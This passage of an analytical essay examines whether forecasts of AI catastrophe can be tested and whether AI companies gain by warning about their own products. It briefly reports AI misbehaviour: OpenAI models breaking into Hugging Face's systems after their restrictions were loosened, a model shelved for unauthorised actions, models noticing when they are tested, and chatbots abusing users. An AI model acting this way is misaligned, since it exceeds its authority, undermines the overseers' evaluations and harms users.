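If she thinks most of the danger lies near the end of the decade, she should lower her estimate even less. If she had put only 0.1 percentage points on the first year, her estimate would fall from 10 to 9.9 per cent.

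An observer learns just as little. Suppose he starts out undecided between her and a sceptic who puts the ten-year risk at 0.1 per cent. A quiet year is 99 per cent likely if she is right and 99.99 per cent likely if the sceptic is, so his confidence in her falls from 50 to 49.8 per cent. Ten quiet years bring it down to 47.4 per cent. Confident forecasts are much easier to test. Three quiet years would cut his confidence in someone who had put the risk over that period at 70 per cent from 50 to 23 per cent, as long as the forecast's conditions held. The complaint that people have been predicting doom for years and everyone is still here therefore has real force against confident, near-term forecasts, but almost none against a forecast of 10 per cent over a decade.

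Forecasters can also restart a ten-year forecast every January. That is consistent if they think the yearly risk is constant, but an outsider can't distinguish it from endless postponement. *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a mid-2025 post addressed to the AI-safety community, compares the community's talk of doom to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise forever but loops. The post proposes that if the situation in January 2028 feels much as it did in 2025, the community should stop and reconsider its focus on doom. One commenter replied that most people he knew with short timelines expected the crucial period to come around 2032 to 2037, so being alive and well in 2028 would prove little. He is right by the arithmetic above, but a date for reconsidering is still useful because forecasters can agree in advance which developments, short of extinction, they expect by then.

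### AI 2027 and its grades

The AI Futures Project did something like this when it published *AI 2027* in April 2025. The scenario runs nearly month by month, from unreliable AI agents in 2025 to the automation of coding in early 2027 and superintelligence by the end of that year. In one of its two endings, AI kills humanity in 2030. The project's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI and published a similar forecast in 2021. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a reader who missed the date on the 2021 forecast could take it for a somewhat garbled but reasonable history of the following four years. Scott Alexander, who wrote that assessment, also co-wrote *AI 2027*.

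In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They judged that measurable quantities had moved at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, so a change the scenario placed a year away took about 18 months. They had predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5. They had predicted annualised revenue of 18 billion dollars for the leading company, and OpenAI reached about 20 billion. They had also predicted that this company would lead its rivals by three to nine months, but later judged the real lead to be two months at most.

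The 65 per cent figure depends on several choices. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category to keep that subject from dominating. If they had averaged the individual predictions, the figure would have been 75 per cent. For the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, the pace was 104 per cent of one version of their forecast and 66 per cent of another, because the graph they had published in 2025 contained an error. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the overall estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent. But it also removed old predictions from the count, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, on which the scenario had done badly. This makes sense for tracking current progress, but it means the February and August figures don't measure the same thing.

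The comment *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?* (2025) also objects that getting mid-2025 right in early 2025 is not much of a feat, and that the scenario is awkward to grade because it was faster than its authors' median forecast. Short-range forecasts do seem easier to get right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median respondent to a forecasting survey was about right on two benchmarks, close on two more, and badly off only on a cybersecurity test, where AI beat the forecast by 20 percentage points.

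Almost everything in these grades concerns how capable and valuable AI has become, and very little bears on whether it will turn against people. The scenario did include one relevant prediction, that deployed chatbots would cause no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. Lifland and Kokotajlo concede that Grok's "MechaHitler" episode may count against this, though they had exempted behaviour that users deliberately provoke, and Grok's was partly provoked. If it does count, they were too optimistic. A forecaster could be right about revenue and benchmarks and still be wrong about catastrophe, so a good grade supports the first step of the catastrophe argument but not the last.

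*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, which predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people in all areas, by 2027. It rates three of the main predictions on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to grade, and lists in advance the evidence that would change each verdict. Anthropic's own AGI prediction was too vague to check, so Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* supplied a definition and then put the chance of the prediction coming true at about 6 per cent. Redwood gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but wished the company had also named intermediate steps that people could check.

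### Moving the date

People remember the year in a forecast's title. In January 2026 the *Guardian* reported that a leading AI expert had delayed his "timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". AI Futures Project replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that the coverage had compared two different quantities. The earlier figure, 2027, was the mode, the single most likely year, while the new one was the median, the date by which the forecasters thought the event had an even chance of happening. The two can differ widely. If someone assigns a probability of 18 per cent to 2027, 15 to 2028, 10 to 2029 and 8 to 2030, and spreads the rest over later decades, the mode is 2027 and the median is 2030. Comparing the old mode with the new median made the delay look longer than it was.

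The project also published a record of its members' forecasts, a table of median AGI dates from Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, another of the scenario's authors. They reconstructed some of the early entries from statements about slightly different milestones.

| When they held the view | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* appeared | 2028 | 2031 |
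| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |

The scenario's writers already put the median date later than 2027 when they published it. Their dates then slipped, before moving earlier again in 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The largest change came in November, after METR's report on Anthropic. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the project's update on this change. Its writers all now expected an AI researcher better than any human to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. Lifland's median had been around 2030. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. If METR was right, they estimated, AI's contribution to speeding up research was five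 months ahead of the scenario. Benchmark trends had also accelerated in a way that Kokotajlo had thought only about 4 per cent likely.

The forecast dates have moved both earlier and later, as one would expect from people responding to news. A forecaster who only ever postponed would look like a preacher resetting the date of the apocalypse. Mowshowitz broadly agrees with the new direction, but thinks that many of those revising their dates had ignored evidence available months earlier, and that some are now overreacting. Within two weeks, Croxton (2026) reported the revised forecasts to readers of the military news site Defense One in *'I was seriously wrong'*.

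Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the forecasters moved the wrong way. He uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff work with AI. Between June and October, the length of real task that OpenAI's systems could finish four times out of five grew much more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's test results implied. Real work is messier than an automatically marked benchmark, and he says the gap between results on the two is widening. METR's estimate concerned well-specified tests, so both findings could be true. They would then support different conclusions about whether the scenario is running early or late, even though the scenario is unusually easy to check.

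The authors also changed what they were forecasting. In August they announced that their dates would from then on assume that development goes as fast as is technically possible. Their earlier notes had implied that the dates allowed for deliberate slowdowns, although some authors had been assuming there would be none. The change makes the forecasts easier to interpret but harder to prove wrong. If laboratories or governments slow AI down in 2027, as the authors want, a missed date will no longer show that the forecast was wrong. *Consider chilling out in 2028* anticipated a version of this problem. If *AI 2027* fails to come true, it argued, people could say that the scenario changed events by going viral, and conclude that they should keep issuing warnings.

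### Bets on the end of the world

Someone who expects human extinction gains nothing from an ordinary bet on it, because they would not be alive to collect. Prepaid bets solve this by paying the pessimist first. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky 100 dollars. If AI has not ended the world before 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky owes him 200 dollars, adjusted for inflation.

How much this reveals about Yudkowsky's beliefs depends on what else he could do with the money. The bet is a 13-year loan that he has to repay only if the world survives. If r is the yearly interest rate after inflation at which he could otherwise borrow, he breaks even when the probability p of the world ending in time is

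p = 1 − (1 + r)¹³ / 2

If the interest rate above inflation is zero, Yudkowsky must believe in a 50 per cent chance of doom by 2030 for the bet to be worthwhile. At 3 per cent interest he needs 27 per cent, and at 5 per cent only 6. Most people pay more than 5 per cent above inflation on an unsecured loan, so a person who thought the risk negligible might take the bet too. The sum is also tiny for both men. Yudkowsky's stated reason for betting, which was partly a joke, was that Caplan had never lost a public bet, so getting him to bet on the world's survival might help it to survive.

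Larger stakes would reveal more, but the sceptic has to trust the pessimist to repay the money years later, even though the pessimist gains only by spending it before the predicted catastrophe. Everyday decisions can serve as informal bets. Some people in AI-safety circles say there is no point in saving for retirement, and someone who really stops saving has staked far more than 100 dollars on that claim. This test works only for forecasts of high probability, though. Someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent still has, by that estimate, a 90 per cent chance of needing a pension, so they should keep saving almost as before, and doing so isn't hypocritical.

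Bets on the steps towards catastrophe are easier to settle than bets on catastrophe itself. In early 2022 Christiano put the chance of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 below 8 per cent, and Yudkowsky put it above 16 per cent. They staked credibility rather than money. An AI system did win gold, so on this evidence alone, an observer who had thought their two views of AI progress equally likely should have raised the probability of Yudkowsky's to at least 67 per cent. But both had thought a gold unlikely, and the result does not show whether such a system would be dangerous.

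### Whether false alarms cost later warnings

Researchers have studied the cry-wolf effect, in which people discount warnings after earlier ones proved false, most closely in tornado warnings. About three quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 and found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. When that share rose by one standard deviation, expected deaths rose by 12 to 29 per cent and injuries by 14 to 32 per cent. This is the most worrying result in the literature because it is based on casualties rather than on what people say they would do. But Simmons and Sutter didn't observe anyone ignoring a warning, and areas with many false alarms may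 differ in other ways that the study couldn't fully adjust for.

Survey results are mixed. Joseph Ripberger and colleagues (2015) found in *False Alarms and Missed Events* that people who lived with more false alarms noticed them, trusted the weather service less and were less inclined to act on the next warning. Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015) interviewed about 800 people for *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* and also found less protective action in counties with more false alarms. But a county's actual false alarm rate didn't predict the rate its residents thought they had experienced, so it is hard to say how false alarms would have changed their behaviour.

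JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern states and found no such effect. The actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether people took shelter, and people who thought more of the warnings were false were, if anything, more likely to take shelter. The studies disagree partly because they used different measures. Simmons and Sutter counted deaths, Ripberger's team asked about trust and intentions, and Lim's team asked people how they respond to warnings. The effect probably exists but is modest, and it may vary from place to place.

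The most useful study for AI is a laboratory experiment, *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, 2015), in which people used a forecaster's advice to decide whether to treat roads against ice. Participants followed the advice less when it raised many false alarms, but slightly reducing the number of false alarms made little difference. Telling them the probability of freezing improved their decisions more. This favours the commentator who gives a 10 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone over the one who says it will, because an uneventful decade doesn't refute a 10 per cent risk.

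People hear many tornado warnings and learn within the hour which were false, but audiences for AI forecasts may never agree on which ones failed. The past cases closest to AI are therefore warnings that predicted a large, slow-moving disaster by a specific date.

### Ehrlich's famines and the millennium bug

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines did strike Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Cambodia, but by most estimates they killed a few million people, and the world's death rate fell. Ehrlich had written that the deaths would come "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now", so his forecast can't be defended by saying that precautions worked. Defenders sometimes still credit the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yield crops and fertiliser, with preventing the deaths, and suggest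 that warnings like his helped to prompt it.

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon, who thought human ingenuity would keep resources plentiful, offered to bet on the price of any raw materials over any period longer than a year. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose 200 dollars' worth each of chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. If the combined inflation-adjusted price rose by 1990, Simon would pay the difference, and if it fell, Ehrlich would. The world's population grew by about 800 million over the decade, and all five metals became cheaper. Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for 576.07 dollars.

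Ehrlich's cheque to Simon is weaker evidence against the pessimists than people often assume. *Luck or Skill?* (Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski, 2010) found that Ehrlich would have won the same bet in about 61 per cent of the ten-year periods between 1900 and 2008. The two men also bet on metal prices because they could measure them, so the result did not test the forecast of famine that had made Ehrlich famous. Like a benchmark score used as a stand-in for the arrival of superintelligence, the bet was informative only to the extent that the stand-in was a good one.

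Ehrlich's failed forecasts did not end his public career. He received a MacArthur "genius grant" in the year he paid Simon, and was still giving television interviews about overpopulation and extinction in 2023. His failures seem to have made other people's warnings less credible, since critics of environmental alarm have cited him for decades. In the AI debate, too, a commentator who overclaims may keep most of the attention while more careful colleagues lose credibility.

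Y2K, the millennium bug, is a harder case to judge. Older software stored years as two digits, so on 1 January 2000 many computers would read the new year as 1900. People feared failures in banks, power grids and air traffic control. The consultancy Gartner estimated the worldwide cost of repairs at 300 to 600 billion dollars. Almost nothing serious happened, which could mean that the repairs worked or that the danger was small all along.

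One way to separate the two explanations is to look at places that did little to prepare. The economist John Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, pointed out that countries and organisations that had started late or spent little came through about as well as those that had spent heavily, which suggests that much of the money was wasted. But the countries that spent less also relied less on old computer systems, and they benefited from repairs that software makers had already made for everyone. The bug was real. In Sheffield, a hospital computer that mishandled the date miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. It seems likely that programmers prevented a good deal of expensive disruption, that predictions of social collapse were far too strong, and that some of the spending was unnecessary.

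For AI there may be no equivalent of Sheffield, and no under-prepared country to use as a comparison. A dangerous system built by one laboratory would expose everyone, including countries that took precautions. If no such system appears, there will be no similar world without the precautions to compare with ours. Engineers also knew what caused the millennium bug, could find it in the code and could test the repair by setting a computer's clock forward, whereas there is no agreed repair for misaligned superintelligence. People who cite Y2K for or against AI warnings are relying on a case that is much easier to interpret than AI.

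### What the AI warnings actually promised

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that people who proclaimed that AGI was imminent have oversold the technology. He has long criticized AI companies' claims, but he also wants more work on safety and thinks that even 10 or 20 years would not be long to prepare. He fears that people who have heard too many premature alarms will not take it seriously when real AGI arrives. He approvingly quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says the forecasts of the "doomer community" have almost always been wrong.

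Defenders reply that few safety advocates have ever named a date that has since passed, and that critics rarely quote one. The original statements mostly support the defenders. The most common example is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI wrote that it would hold back the full version because of "concerns about malicious applications", meaning fake news, impersonation, spam and abuse, but newspapers reported that it considered the model too dangerous to release. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure it was right. It released larger versions in stages, and the whole model in November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. Holding GPT-2 back may have been overcautious, but OpenAI had not predicted a catastrophe, and the misuse it worried about did become common later, with much better models.

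The table compares other supposed failures with what the person or organisation said.

| Who and when | What they said | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, November 2014 | Risk of "something seriously dangerous" within five years, "10 years at most" | Date passed; failed on an ordinary reading |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | AI will read scans better than radiologists within five years, though "it might be ten" | Five years passed without it; a forecast about jobs, not catastrophe |
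| Future of Life Institute, March 2023 | Laboratories should pause for six months | A demand, with no date for any harm |
| Geoffrey Hinton, May 2023 | AI more intelligent than people in 5 to 20 years | Open until 2043 |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | AI agents "may" join the workforce in 2025 | A possibility, hard to call either way |

Musk's forecast is the clearest miss, and he had added that it was "not a case of crying wolf". Ben Garfinkel describes two older misses in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). In 1999 Yudkowsky, then about 20, expected nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and to wipe out humanity by default. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. Yudkowsky has long since disowned these views, and the first isn't about AI, but both were forecasts of drastic change by a stated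 date, and both were wrong.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five of the 11 forecasts it tracks as settled and counts four of those as misses, including Hinton's about radiologists and Altman's about agents. Those two grades depend on how the forecasts are read, since Hinton had allowed for ten years and Altman had written "may". The people who have most often missed dated forecasts about AI are those promoting it. The ledger's compilers collect the most prominent predictions, so the record isn't representative, and none of the five settled forecasts is about catastrophe.

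The defenders' reply is therefore mostly accurate, but it is weak evidence of forecasting skill, because most forecasters avoided the risk of naming a date before 2023 and so had none to miss. Marcus's charge that the forecasts of rapid progress were wildly off has also weakened. In the summer of 2025 he wrote that timelines of two to three years didn't "pass the sniff test", and he saw no evidence that AI could outdo human scientists outside menial work. An AI system has since solved a Millennium Prize Problem. By their own grading, the forecasters he was criticising expected faster progress than occurred, but most people erred further in the other direction. Todd found that anyone who had read the AI companies' "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well.

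Marcus could still be right about audiences. Ripberger's team found that people notice how many tornado warnings are false, but in Trainor's survey people's estimates of the false-alarm rate they had experienced had little relation to the real rate. If impressions of AI forecasts are equally inaccurate, people who believe AI alarmists have often been wrong may discount their warnings whether or not that is true. Newspapers that reported a delayed date for humanity's destruction probably reinforced that belief. Safety organisations probably do too when they propose strict rules for models that turn out to be harmless. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit, put models trained with as few as 10²³ computing operations in a class that might pose an existential risk if badly misaligned, although Meta had already released a model above that level for anyone to download. The proposal was a precaution,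 but it is easy to quote as a prediction.

Two recent forecasts come due by November 2027, and both may be hard to judge. Mother Jones quotes Christiano as saying in November 2026 that there is "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government, a view it calls an outlier even among people who worry about AI. His six months end in May, but he didn't put a number on "reasonable chance". If he meant something like 10 per cent, he thought the disaster probably wouldn't happen, and a spring without one wouldn't show he was wrong. Lifland said he was very worried that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. An OpenAI researcher objected that some people use that phrase to mean extinction and others something much milder, so November 2027 could pass without agreement on whether Lifland was right.

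## Whether AI companies gain by warning about their own products

A company can profit from a forecast of catastrophe long before anyone can test it. Many critics think this is why AI companies warn about their own products, but they disagree about how the companies profit. Some say the warnings convince customers and investors that the product must be extraordinarily powerful. Some say talk of a future catastrophe draws attention away from harm the companies do now. Others say frightened governments will pass rules that hurt the companies' rivals. A company could gain in one of these ways and not the others, and each would lead it to behave differently.

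### Danger as an advertisement

Lee Vinsel, who studies science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word criti-hype for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". The word applies to critics as well as companies. A critic who warns that an app can control people's minds repeats what the app's makers tell advertisers, but calls it terrible instead of wonderful. Vice's *cyber big tech wants you to think ai will kill us all*, a podcast interview with Vinsel, applies the idea to people who predict ruin while selling something.

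Richard Seymour used the word in this sense in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), eight days after Coxon resigned. He argues that the warnings rest on a confusion about the word "goal". In his account, a language model is a fixed mathematical function, and researchers who say it has a goal are describing a regularity in its behaviour. People who forecast catastrophe then treat the goal as something inside the machine that can cause actions and generate further goals, such as staying switched on, which makes the product sound far more impressive than software. Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say. But he thinks the fear also helps people who consider themselves conscientious justify the work, because they can say that worse people will build the machine if they stop.

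His point about justification is stronger than his point about goals, because a guided missile has no inner life but still pursues a target. Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026), an Italian summary of his article, reports his view that in the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's models simply did what OpenAI had prepared them to do when it gave them tools and loosened their restrictions. But OpenAI had set them a test, not an attack on another company, and people worry about that difference.

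In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Michael Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, argues that AI companies' enormous valuations explain the alarm. He says the most valuable companies in history have to look as if they sell the most powerful technology in history, and nothing sounds more powerful than technology that could end history. He jokes that if AI can destroy civilisation, it can surely deal with some work emails. Coxon insisted that his warning was not a marketing stunt, but Serazio replies that a sincere warning can also work as an advertisement, whether or not anyone intends it to.

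Paris Marx, a Canadian technology critic, makes a similar case in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026), saying that stories of rogue agents win press coverage and impress potential investors. Ng made the same two points at a summit in New Delhi in October, according to NDTV Profit. He said it was ridiculous for any business to claim its product could wipe out humanity, but that the claim does convince investors the technology must be powerful.

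None of these critics measured the warnings' effect on anyone, and their argument is more plausible for investors than for customers. A company that wants an email assistant can try one for a month, and will learn much more from that than from its maker's estimate of the risk of catastrophe. An investor has to guess what the models will do in ten years, so a frightening forecast could well influence the guess. Serazio's own research suggests that companies don't use fear when they advertise to customers. He studied more than 70 television commercials for AI, and the themes he names are efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment.

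### Distraction and blame

Seymour also argues for the distraction hypothesis, that talk of AI catastrophe draws attention away from harms AI already causes. He says unfounded threats divert both opposition and regulation away from wage cuts that employers justify with automation that doesn't work yet, the water and energy that data centres use, and fraud by people who exploit poorly protected systems. Marx likewise thinks the companies' damage to the environment is the greater threat.

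A related argument is that warnings about AI can help companies avoid blame. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* borrows the writer Dan Davies's phrase "accountability sink" for an arrangement in which responsibility disappears because no person seems to have made the decision. On this argument, discussing what a superintelligence might decide draws attention away from what its makers are deciding. Ng made the same point by noting that nobody blames the hammer when someone dents a wall with it, but an AI company has an incentive to say "my rogue AI did it".

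The blame argument fits some company behaviour, since a firm whose agents break into someone else's computers would rather discuss the nature of the agents than its own security settings. It is harder to believe that companies use warnings as a deliberate distraction. Amodei, the executive most associated with warnings, also told CBS News that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years (*Why Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends so much time warning*), which someone trying to stop people worrying about wages would be unlikely to say. The Contrarian also concedes that the September alarm got more lawmakers to talk seriously about regulation, which companies that wanted to be left alone would not have welcomed.

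### Rules that hurt rivals

Regulatory capture happens when firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. The American Conservative's *Give Us a Monopoly or Everyone Dies!* draws on George Stigler, a Chicago economist who won a Nobel prize partly for his work on the subject. Complying with a rule costs large and small firms roughly the same amount, so it takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue. Suppose a safety law cost every developer a hypothetical $10 million a year. The expense would be negligible for Anthropic, which took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but a start-up with $20 million in revenue would lose half of it.

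The magazine cites American airlines, which warned for four decades before deregulation in 1978 that competition would make planes crash. Flying has since become cheaper and safer. The magazine also cites Philip Morris, which had about half of the American cigarette market and lobbied for a tobacco law that banned free samples and billboards, which new brands would have needed to attract smokers. These cases show that a warning about safety can serve an established firm, and the tobacco case shows that such a warning can also be true, because cigarettes do kill people.

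Ng says, more specifically, that companies that have spent billions on training find it very annoying when someone publishes a comparable model that anyone can use for free, and that they stoke fear so that governments will block such models. The National Memo's *The Big Whine* suggests that companies might also want the government to protect them from lawsuits when their systems cause a disaster.

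Seymour and Marx, who write for left-wing audiences, think alarm about AI prevents useful regulation, whereas the American Conservative argues that it produces harmful regulation. Both views could be right if alarm leads to strict rules on hypothetical systems and none on existing ones, but then we would expect AI companies to lobby for rules on hypothetical systems and against rules on existing ones.

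### Scott Alexander's reply

In October 2026 Scott Alexander called all of these theories clearly false in Astral Codex Ten and gave three reasons.

Alexander begins with experts who have no company to promote, chiefly the respondents to the AI Impacts survey. He cites their estimates of the danger and adds that 72 per cent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, now campaign about the danger. The third, Yann LeCun, isn't worried, and he runs an AI company worth 3 billion dollars. Alexander also cites former employees such as Christiano and Kokotajlo, and concludes that people inside the companies are no more likely to raise the alarm than people who left or never joined.

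Alexander also shows that the executives held these fears before they had AI companies to promote. In October 2013 Amodei, who did not yet work in the technology industry, took part in a debate with Yudkowsky about strategy towards dangerous AI. The record runs to 62 pages. In February 2015, ten months before he helped to found OpenAI, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Musk said in 2014 that AI was like "summoning the demon", and later gave 10 million dollars to AI safety research.

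In *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen* (2026), the economics writer Noah Smith argues that the plots supposedly behind AI companies' warnings would be terrible business. He imagines a door-to-door salesman offering a microwave that cooks perfectly but will leave the buyer's family unable to work again and has a 2 to 25 per cent chance of wiping out the human race. Smith says he would see the man out and call the FBI.

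The evidence that independent experts are worried is good, though the survey's broader question doesn't support Hubinger's ten-year figure. Insiders and outsiders are also hard to separate, since Christiano, whom Alexander counts among those who left, now sits on OpenAI's board. Still, if so many people with nothing to sell are worried, some executives may be worried for the same reasons, without any commercial motive.

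The early statements rule out the idea that Amodei, Altman and Musk made up the fear to sell a product, but the fear may still help to sell it now. Serazio says the pitch works whether or not anyone intends it, and Seymour grants that the believers are sincere. Even The Dossier's *AI Doomers Don’t Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It* says most are sincere, but calls Anthropic's version "commercially useful". Alexander's history doesn't contradict the claim that the fear helps sales, and may help to explain it. Founders who sincerely believe that AI will transform or end the world may be better at raising money than those who expect a useful office tool. The industry would then have many leaders who are sincerely frightened.

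Altman's 2015 statement also shows how someone can sincerely fear AI and favor a policy that could benefit them. He wanted regulation that would, ideally, slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys. People who propose such a rule usually consider themselves good guys, so they would expect it to help them.

Another of Alexander's anecdotes counts against the sales-pitch theory, at least for OpenAI's early years. In 2017 Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley proposed a coalition of laboratories to prevent an arms race, and recalls that Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's leaders, kept asking how this would help the company raise money and win. Brockman apparently thought caution would distract from fundraising rather than help it.

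Whether alarm is bad for business depends on the message. Telling people that a product will probably kill them is a bad pitch, as Smith's salesman shows, but it could be an excellent pitch to say that the technology is extremely dangerous and that this company can handle it when others can't. Much of what Amodei says is close to the second message. Hubinger's post was different, because no marketing department would have admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

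### What companies have done

Companies' actions can help to separate these explanations when sincerity and profit would lead to different choices. They often wouldn't.

Anthropic's filing for its stock-market flotation, which tells investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", seems at first to be strong evidence. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026) compares a draft with the equivalent document from SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI company xAI. Risks took up about 80 of 261 pages in Anthropic's draft and 38 of 277 in SpaceX's. They took up 93 of 335 pages in Anthropic's public version, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. An undated analysis by The State of AI points out that warnings used to carry little risk for Anthropic and helped its brand, whereas a company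 can be liable for what it tells investors in a prospectus.

But liability mostly pushes companies to disclose more, because shareholders sue over omitted risks and rarely over exaggerated ones. After Hubinger publicly put the chance of extinction above 10 per cent, Anthropic's lawyers could hardly have left the subject out of the filing, whatever its executives believed. The filing is also a pitch to investors, and Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* notes that Anthropic presents the flotation as a step towards reducing the danger.

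The less dramatic admissions are more useful to investors. Anthropic wrote that models may realise when it is testing them, which makes their safety harder to judge, and that it may not discover some of their abilities until after release. These statements make the product sound unreliable rather than powerful. Anthropic also called the returns on its safety spending unclear. In a sample week in July, safety work got about 6 per cent of its AI research computing power, which seems little for a company that thinks its technology could end humanity.

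OpenAI stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because its own researchers had raised safety concerns. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that the company said it had to weigh the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. Shelving a finished model is expensive, but a company that cared only about profit might also have held it back, because an assistant that does things its users haven't authorised is a bad product. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

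Anthropic's delay is more informative. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company would put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted this, so Anthropic was not fixing a faulty product. The delay also has a cost, since Anthropic had told investors that new models drive its revenue. Amodei called six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In September he had asked the whole industry to slow down, which required little of any one company, and Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days later.

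A sceptic can still offer other explanations for the delay. Outsiders can't check whether Anthropic would have been ready to start in November anyway. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the announcement came amid growing criticism from the AI-safety community, which the company once considered its closest ally. Anthropic recruits from that community, so it may have wanted to repair its reputation there. Amodei has said the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with progress by January. An extension would be much harder to explain as public relations if a rival were releasing a stronger model at the time.

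AI companies' lobbying doesn't fit a simple theory of regulatory capture. If strict rules protected the biggest AI companies, those companies should all want them. But Anthropic pays for campaigns in favour of regulation, while Brockman, now OpenAI's president, has donated to Leading the Future, which opposes strict rules. According to a passage Belshaw quotes in *AIs and alignment with human values*, OpenAI lobbied for lighter regulation while publicly calling for more government involvement. The capture theory predicts the opposite, but this does fit the theory that public alarm is for show.

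Anthropic's lobbying is closer to what Ng describes, though critics disagree about what is wrong with it. Zeteo's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* argues that a draft bill Anthropic is promoting in Congress is far too weak, because regulators would block a model only if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than a billion dollars of damage. The bill would probably spare most start-ups, whose models are rarely that capable, but it could stop someone from giving away a very powerful model, which is the competition Ng says the companies fear.

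How companies treat their own staff is also evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, argues that a company using extinction as marketing would want its employees to talk about it. He says laboratories instead discourage them through cultural pressure and sometimes by withholding permission, especially at Anthropic, and the most worried people feel they have to resign before they can speak. Seymour assumes the opposite about Hubinger, calling his post officially sanctioned. Mowshowitz's point is evidence against a campaign that relies on employees, but a company might still want its chief executive to give carefully worded warnings while its researchers keep quiet.

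Warnings also create legal risk. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, reports that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. The companies' public statements about catastrophe over the past decade would help the plaintiffs prove "knowingly". That makes the warnings a poor strategy if the companies wanted protection from lawsuits, as the National Memo suspects.

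### How investors and customers responded

According to The New Republic's *Someone Should Maybe Do Something About the AI Apocalypse, Right?*, the industry keeps telling people that AI could kill them because this excites investors, and companies often raise huge sums soon after a warning. The timing alone is weak evidence that the warnings attract investment, because a company that warns every month and raises money twice a year will always have warned shortly before it raises money, even if investors ignore the warnings.

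Critics of alarm about AI disagree on how it affects investment. Ng says that extinction talk attracts investors. Jensen Huang, then the chief executive of Nvidia, said in January 2026 that it scares them away, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has a problem*.

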